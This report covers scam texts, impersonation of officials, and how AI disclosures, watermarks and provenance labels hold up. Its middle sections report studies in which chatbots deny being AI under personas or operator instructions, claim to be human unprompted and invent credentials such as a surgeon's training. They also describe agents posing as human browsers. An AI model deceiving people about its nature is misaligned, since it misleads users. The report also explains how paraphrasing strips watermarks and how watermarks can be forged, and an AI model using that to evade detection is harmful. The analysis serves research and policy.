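In December 2021, fraudsters sent texts under the name of OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and almost 800 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million. The government set up a register of sender names in March 2022 and made registration compulsory at the end of January 2023. An organisation now has to prove its identity with its official registration number before it can use a name. The companies that deliver the texts check each name against the register. If a name is missing, the recipient sees "Likely-SCAM" instead, so recipients don't have to notice for themselves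 that a label is missing.

Singapore's regulator reported that text message scams fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The register probably caused only part of that drop. Scams were unusually common in the first of those quarters because of the OCBC attack, banks had since stopped putting links in their texts, and registration was still voluntary. The total number of scams reported to the police almost doubled, from 23,933 in 2021 to 46,563 in 2023, so some fraudsters may have moved from texts to other channels.

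Since July 2024, nearly all Singaporean government agencies have sent their texts under a single name, "gov.sg". Each text gives the agency's full name and ends with a statement that it is an automated message from the Singapore government. This is one of the few official labels that disclose both who sent a message and that it was automated, although "automated" does not mean that AI wrote the text. People only have to remember one name, and they can ignore a text that claims to be from the tax office but arrives under a different one.

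Reported cases of impersonation of officials rose after the change, from 589 in the first half of 2024 to 1,762 in the first half of 2025, according to police figures. The single name may still have worked for texts, because many of these scams used phone calls and messaging apps, which the register does not cover. In November 2025 the government ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on iMessage and Google Messages from posing as "gov.sg" or other agencies. Both apps can deliver messages over the internet and show them in the same inbox as ordinary texts, so a user may not realise that nobody has checked the name.

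Other governments show the result of the check in different ways. Australia ran a voluntary pilot from December 2023 and then made registration compulsory, with unregistered names due to appear as "Unverified" from 1 July 2026. It is too early to judge the effect on scams. Ireland began replacing unregistered names with "Likely Scam" in July 2025 and planned to block such texts later. "Unverified" is a weaker warning than "Likely Scam", but it is more accurate for a small charity that has forgotten to register.

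Hong Kong instead marks genuine senders. Since December 2023, only registered organisations have been able to use sender names that begin with "#". Recipients have to know about the symbol and notice when it is missing, so the scheme depends more on public attention than Singapore's does.

All these registers check only the sender name. A fraudster can still use an ordinary mobile number and begin the message "This is the Australian Taxation Office". The register makes that lie less convincing, because the real office's name does not appear as the sender, but it does not stop the message.

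### Fake base stations

A text can also reach a phone without passing through the operator that checks the register. Criminals in several countries have used portable transmitters that imitate part of a mobile network and send texts directly to nearby phones under any name the criminals choose. The operator never handles these texts, so it can't check the name against the register or block them.

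In March 2025 a man drove around London with such a device in his car, sending texts that appeared to come from government bodies and other trusted organisations. A court jailed him for more than a year. Police in Thailand and New Zealand have made similar arrests. The method requires equipment and a person near the victims, both of which police can find, so it is riskier than sending texts from abroad.

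A single official name could make a successful forgery more harmful. People who have learned to trust every text from "gov.sg" may be less suspicious of a fake one, especially if their phone shows it in the same thread as real messages. More registration will not stop such forgeries. Phones have to refuse connections to networks that can't prove their identity, and some now let users switch off the oldest and least secure type of connection.

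### Officials imitated on private apps

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looked like an email address for the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable that The Washington Post reported, the impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and probably used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style. Officials said the attempts were unsophisticated and had not succeeded.

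The name looked like a government address, but it was only text that the account holder had typed. A message from a real state.gov email account would at least have had to pass the department's own mail checks. Signal messages travel over the internet as encrypted data, so no phone carrier attests to the caller's number and no text register checks the name. Signal requires a phone number to open an account, but that doesn't connect the account to a particular official.

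Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering a conversation, even one with an impostor. It does not establish who the other person is. Users can compare a code to confirm that they are connected to each other's devices, but a foreign minister who hears from "Rubio" for the first time has no earlier code to compare, and would have to reach the real Rubio another way to check it.

The Rubio case was part of a wider pattern. The FBI had warned in May 2025 that people were impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, often to move the conversation to another app. It also emerged that month that someone had been calling and texting senators, governors and business executives while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some who took the calls thought the voice sounded like hers, though the calls did not come from her number. A carrier can correctly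 give an A rating to a call from an impostor who doesn't spoof a number, because the caller is entitled to use that number.

In February 2025, fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. One victim, Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which the police later froze. The kidnapping story gave the fraudsters a reason to ask for secrecy and speed, which discouraged victims from checking the request.

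A labelling law would probably not have helped the targets of any of these calls, since the callers were already breaking more serious laws. The best defence for targets is to end the conversation and contact the official's office through a number they found themselves. Governments could make this easier by publishing which apps their ministers use and never making first contact from a private account. An impostor's message on Signal looks much less strange when real officials do business there.

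### Genuine senders and false messages

Authentication is useful because callers who can't fake a bank's number or a ministry's name have to persuade people without it. But even a perfect check shows only which number, account or registered organisation a message came from, and someone else may have gained control of it. In January 2024, attackers took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's official X account after getting a phone company to transfer the account's phone number to their own device. They used the account to post a fake announcement that the agency had approved a new kind of Bitcoin investment, and the price of Bitcoin briefly jumped.

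The rightful sender can also be wrong or dishonest. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency alerted phones across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee had sent the alert by mistake, and the agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction on the same system. The alert would have passed every technical check of who sent it. A government that intended to mislead people could pass the same checks, and putting its real name on the message would satisfy the American rule against covert propaganda.

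## How well AI disclosures and marks hold up in use

A phone carrier checks a caller's number once, in the seconds before it connects the call, but an AI label depends on three steps. Whoever runs the AI has to include the label, it has to survive while people save, crop and rewrite the content, and a platform has to show it to the reader. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found labels disappearing at every step.

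### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

The simplest AI label is a chatbot's own answer when someone asks what it is. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes that developers train models to answer truthfully every time. This would work even if a company that builds a service on somebody else's model leaves the notice off its website, and on phone calls, where there is no screen to display one. It also wouldn't interrupt role-playing games unless a player asked.

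One study tested six text models, asking each one 20 versions of the question of whether it was an AI, under 35 different system prompts (hidden instructions from the operator). When the prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant, all but one of the models almost always said they were AI. When the prompt gave them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most models said so less than half the time. When the prompt forbade them to admit it, all six did so less than 1.5 percent of the time. Adding a line that told the models always to disclose brought the rate back up only slightly, to below 25 percent.

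The persona result is the more worrying one for honest companies. A fraudster will forbid disclosure anyway, but a shop that just calls its helpdesk bot Jane could unintentionally end up with a bot that claims to be human. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a bot has to identify itself as AI when a customer asks.

Most of those models are now old, and the questions were all in English. *RealityTest* (2026), a later study from the same institute, first examined how people ask. It described ambiguous conversations to 784 people from 49 countries and collected 3,152 replies in five languages. Only 31 percent asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Others asked personal questions, such as "Are you married?", or proposed a video call, and 37 percent made no open attempt to find out. People were less direct in dating conversations, probably because the question would insult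 a real match. A model that is truthful only when asked outright will therefore leave many people unsure whether they are talking to an AI.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, and no instructions about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10 and 57 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and Google's models had some of the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13 percent of the time and its newer GPT-5.1 86 percent, so a developer can evidently raise the rate a lot from one model to another. But when the models were given one instruction to hide that they were AI, even the best models' rates fell below 30 percent.

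The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (for text, 26 percent against 18 percent). A single evasive answer is therefore hard to interpret, and a regulator who tests with one standard question could easily pass a bad chatbot or fail a good one.

Models can also hide that they are AI without being asked to. In *Is This a Bot?*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning workshop, Wynne tested eight flagship models on tasks that they could do better by passing for human. Seven claimed to be human without being told to, and all eight hid their identity when the operator instructed them to.

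### Invented credentials

The Zurich accounts on Reddit gained credibility from invented careers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested how readily models make up such careers. Diep gave sixteen downloadable models personas, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. The share of answers acknowledging that the speaker was an AI fell from over 99 percent without a persona to 36 percent with one. Models with the neurosurgeon persona acknowledged it only 3.8 percent of the time in answer to the first question, and in one conversation the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

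Diep did not ask the models whether they were AI, so staying in character was less blatant than flatly denying it. But a patient is more likely to ask about a surgeon's training than whether the surgeon is real.

Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the prompt raised disclosure by the neurosurgeon personas from 23 to 67 percent, while a general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26 percent. The effect was uneven, and disclosure fell in at least one model. One added sentence can therefore make a chatbot much more likely to disclose that it is an AI, but operators would need to test it on the model and persona they plan to use.

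### Agents that do not announce themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for disclosure policies in the public documents of 30 widely used AI agents. For 21 of them, it found no sign that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally left disclosure to their business customers. Only three of the 30 supported watermarking of the images and other media they generate.

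The researchers did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice. The index also stops at the end of 2025, seven months before the EU's duty to give notice began, so it shows what companies did when they had more choice about disclosure.

Six of the 30 agents actively passed for human when they visited websites, sending requests that looked like those of a person using the Chrome browser. Seven published the technical details that a website needs to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed each request cryptographically so that a site could verify it. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, and so need not follow the rules that websites set for automated crawlers.

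*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused an agent that declared itself to be AI. Most of these refusals appeared in no published policy and disappeared when the same agent claimed to be a browser. The refusals also changed what agents told their users on most of the affected pages, so disclosure made the product worse. Creators who label AI videos face a similar penalty from their audiences. Websites could reward agents that identify themselves truthfully by checking signatures like ChatGPT Agent's, but only if they want to admit agents.

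### Signed records attached to files

A picture or video can carry provenance data with it when it is shared, whereas a chatbot's answer ends with the conversation. The main standard for this data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. The standard's records are called Content Credentials.

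When an image generator creates a picture, it also writes a short record of which tool made the picture. The record includes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture that would change if anyone altered the image. The company behind the generator then signs the record cryptographically, much as a phone carrier signs a call. Anyone with compatible software can check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the picture has changed.

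Nobody can forge a valid record without a trusted signing key, so a valid record is strong evidence that the named company's tool processed the file. But the record is very easy to lose, even by accident, because it is stored next to the picture in the file, not in the picture itself. A screenshot does not include it, and converting the file to another format can remove it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record when a user downloaded them with Sora's own button but lost it when the user saved them through the browser.

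Companies add watermarks partly because an image can lose its signed record. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI uses both signed records and SynthID in its images. SynthID is a Google watermark that can remain in the pixels after the record is gone.

### Counting favoured words

In plain text, a watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word (strictly, token) from a list of likely candidates. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a method that uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a favoured word. The division changes at every step, so a reader sees no pattern.

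A detector that has the key can reconstruct each list and count how many words in a text were on it. If the lists hold a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, a human who has never seen them will hit them about *γT* times in *T* words. The detector compares this with the actual number of hits, *g*:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from *γT*. An average human text would score zero, and a high score is hard to explain by chance.

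Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step and is strong enough that 70 percent of the model's words are favoured ones. A 20-word text message then contains 14 favoured words, compared with 10 expected by chance, and scores 4/√5, or about 1.8. A 1,000-word article contains 700, compared with 500 expected by chance, and scores 200/√250, or about 12.6.

| Length in words | Favoured words | Score (*z*) | Human texts that would score as high by chance |
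|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a text message) | 14 | 1.8 | about 1 in 17 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | about 1 in 25,000 |
| 226 (the median Zurich comment) | 158 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (a long article) | 700 | 12.6 | practically none |

Every row has the same share of favoured words and differs only in length. A detector with a threshold score of 1.8 would wrongly flag almost 60,000 of every million human-written text messages. With a threshold of 4, it would flag a 20-word message only if at least 19 of the words were favoured, which this watermark would almost never produce. Texts this short do not need a watermark under the EU's code of practice.

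The 70 percent share is an assumption. It could be much lower in factual writing, because often only one word is correct. At 55 percent, even the long article would score only 3.2.

### The watermark in Claude

Anthropic's Claude models use a different method, based on Google's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that this method does not favour any words. A model normally uses a random number to choose between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, the secret key and the last few words determine that number. The company compares this to a board game in which players use the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the players used pi can check them afterwards.

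This method avoids the objection that watermarks make writing worse. When Google used it for part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot, users' ratings of marked and unmarked responses did not differ significantly. Short texts are still a problem because they contain few word choices to check. The mark is also sparse in computer code, which leaves little choice of words, and in text that Claude has only proofread.

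A detected mark can easily mislead readers because it shows that Claude probably processed the text, but not that Claude wrote it. If a woman writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word of it. The EU's rules do not require a mark on a translation, but a detector would still find one.

Each company also has its own key, so Claude's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking was mainly for images and audio. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, suggests a single public website that would check a text for signed records and then pass it to every participating company's detector.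 That would be much more useful to readers than a dozen separate tools, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

Ordinary readers currently cannot check a text for Claude's watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in a private preview, open only to the kinds of expert groups the EU's code allows for and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law. The watermark now covers most of the company's current models, though six older ones may not apply it reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

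### Models that people run themselves

All this assumes that the company running the model wants to mark its output. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. One of the Zurich team's models, Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight.

The methods above apply the watermark in the software that picks each word, which is separate from the model's weights. When someone uses Claude over the internet, that software runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so the text arrives already marked. Someone who downloads a model runs the software themselves and can use a version without the watermark. They can also leave out signed records and any notice that the text comes from an AI. Google has published code for watermarking the output of downloaded models, but nobody can make a dishonest operator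 use it.

A developer could instead train the model to produce the pattern by itself. But as Puccetti points out, individuals can train open-weight models further, and this could weaken the pattern. A law can still cover most ordinary use by regulating a few companies, since almost all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It will be least effective against an influence operation that can run models on its own computers and has a reason to avoid those companies.

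### Removing and forging watermarks

A mark may not survive rewriting. In the favoured-word method, each list depends on the preceding word, so replacing one word spoils the check on that word and the next. If someone replaced 30 percent of the words at random, the share of favoured words in the example would fall from 70 to about 60 percent. With a detection threshold of 4, the long article would still be detected, at 6.2, but the Zurich comment would drop from 6.0 to 2.9 and be missed.

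Tests suggest that paraphrasing works well for evading detection. The software company Opper summarises several results in *EU AI Act Article 50*. Detection of SynthID's text watermark fell from about 99.8 percent to roughly 50 percent after moderate paraphrasing, and a single rewrite by another language model cut detection below 30 percent for every method in one set of tests. These figures are second-hand, and they are rough because the detection rate depends heavily on the length of the text and on how many false alarms the detector allows.

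Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and argues that one could then question whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person rewrote the text, but not if another AI did, because the text is then still entirely machine-written but has no mark from the model that first wrote it.

Watermarks can also be forged. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed that an attacker who studied a watermarked model's output could imitate the watermark without the key. For less than $50, the attacker could put false marks on other text and remove real ones, with an average success rate above 80 percent. The attacks targeted favoured-word watermarks, so the result may not carry over to the watermark in Claude.

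A forged mark could make a whistleblower's own words look machine-written, or make it look as if a company's model wrote something vile.

Puccetti thinks that a text mark cannot yet be both hard to remove and hard to forge. If a watermark survives heavy editing, it also survives an edit that reverses the meaning, and the detector will still attribute the result to the original model. A signed record prevents this, because any edit breaks the fingerprint, but anyone can delete the record. Using both, as the EU's code requires for most media, gives limited protection, because an attacker can delete the record first and then change the text without removing the watermark.

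Determined attackers are only part of the problem. Most people who post AI content have no reason to remove the marks, so in most cases the marks should be enough if platforms read them and show the result.

### What social media platforms show

In 2025 The Washington Post tested whether social platforms keep the credentials that identify a video as AI-generated. Reporters posted a Sora video, whose credentials included the words "Created using Generative AI", on eight platforms with the default settings. According to the newspaper's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, no platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was AI-generated.

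In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead the work on C2PA, said many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

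Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Four of the five platforms had improved, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

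Whether content was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it, and the platform it was posted on. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. But *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, reports that some images from Meta's AI tool were labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta had marked them with a different kind of metadata, which the other platforms apparently did not act on. In separate testing, Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop before uploading it could strip the metadata that many platforms rely on.

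Meta said in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) that it cannot always label every AI video, because the technology is changing so fast. OpenAI said that Sora was one of dozens of similar tools, many with no safeguards. Both points are true of AI content in general, but they don't excuse these results, because Indicator used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output and posted the content on platforms that had promised to label it. Those are about the easiest conditions for labelling, so content from a tool that doesn't mark its output would presumably get fewer labels.

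The figures may already be out of date. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026), a guide for marketers, reports that YouTube made its labels more prominent during 2026 and began automatically labelling some realistic AI videos whose makers had not declared them. Nobody appears to have published an audit of comparable size since March, so it is unclear whether the laws that took effect in August have made a difference.

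In October, two weeks into YouTube's gradual launch of labels for songs made mainly with AI, the website Token Runner checked nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made. *The Label That Isn't There* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that none had the label, including one upload with over 30 million views. The test was small, and the site had not found any labelled song to confirm that its method worked.

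### Checking without the platform's help

California and the EU now expect companies to offer detectors, so a reader who sees no label can try to check a picture directly. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for these detectors at thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

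These tests took place within days of the deadline, and some of the tools have probably improved since. But each detector is mainly useful for one company's output, so someone who doubts a picture has to guess which generator made it or try every detector. If none of them finds anything, the picture may still have come from one of the seven companies without a detector, or from a model running on somebody's own computer.
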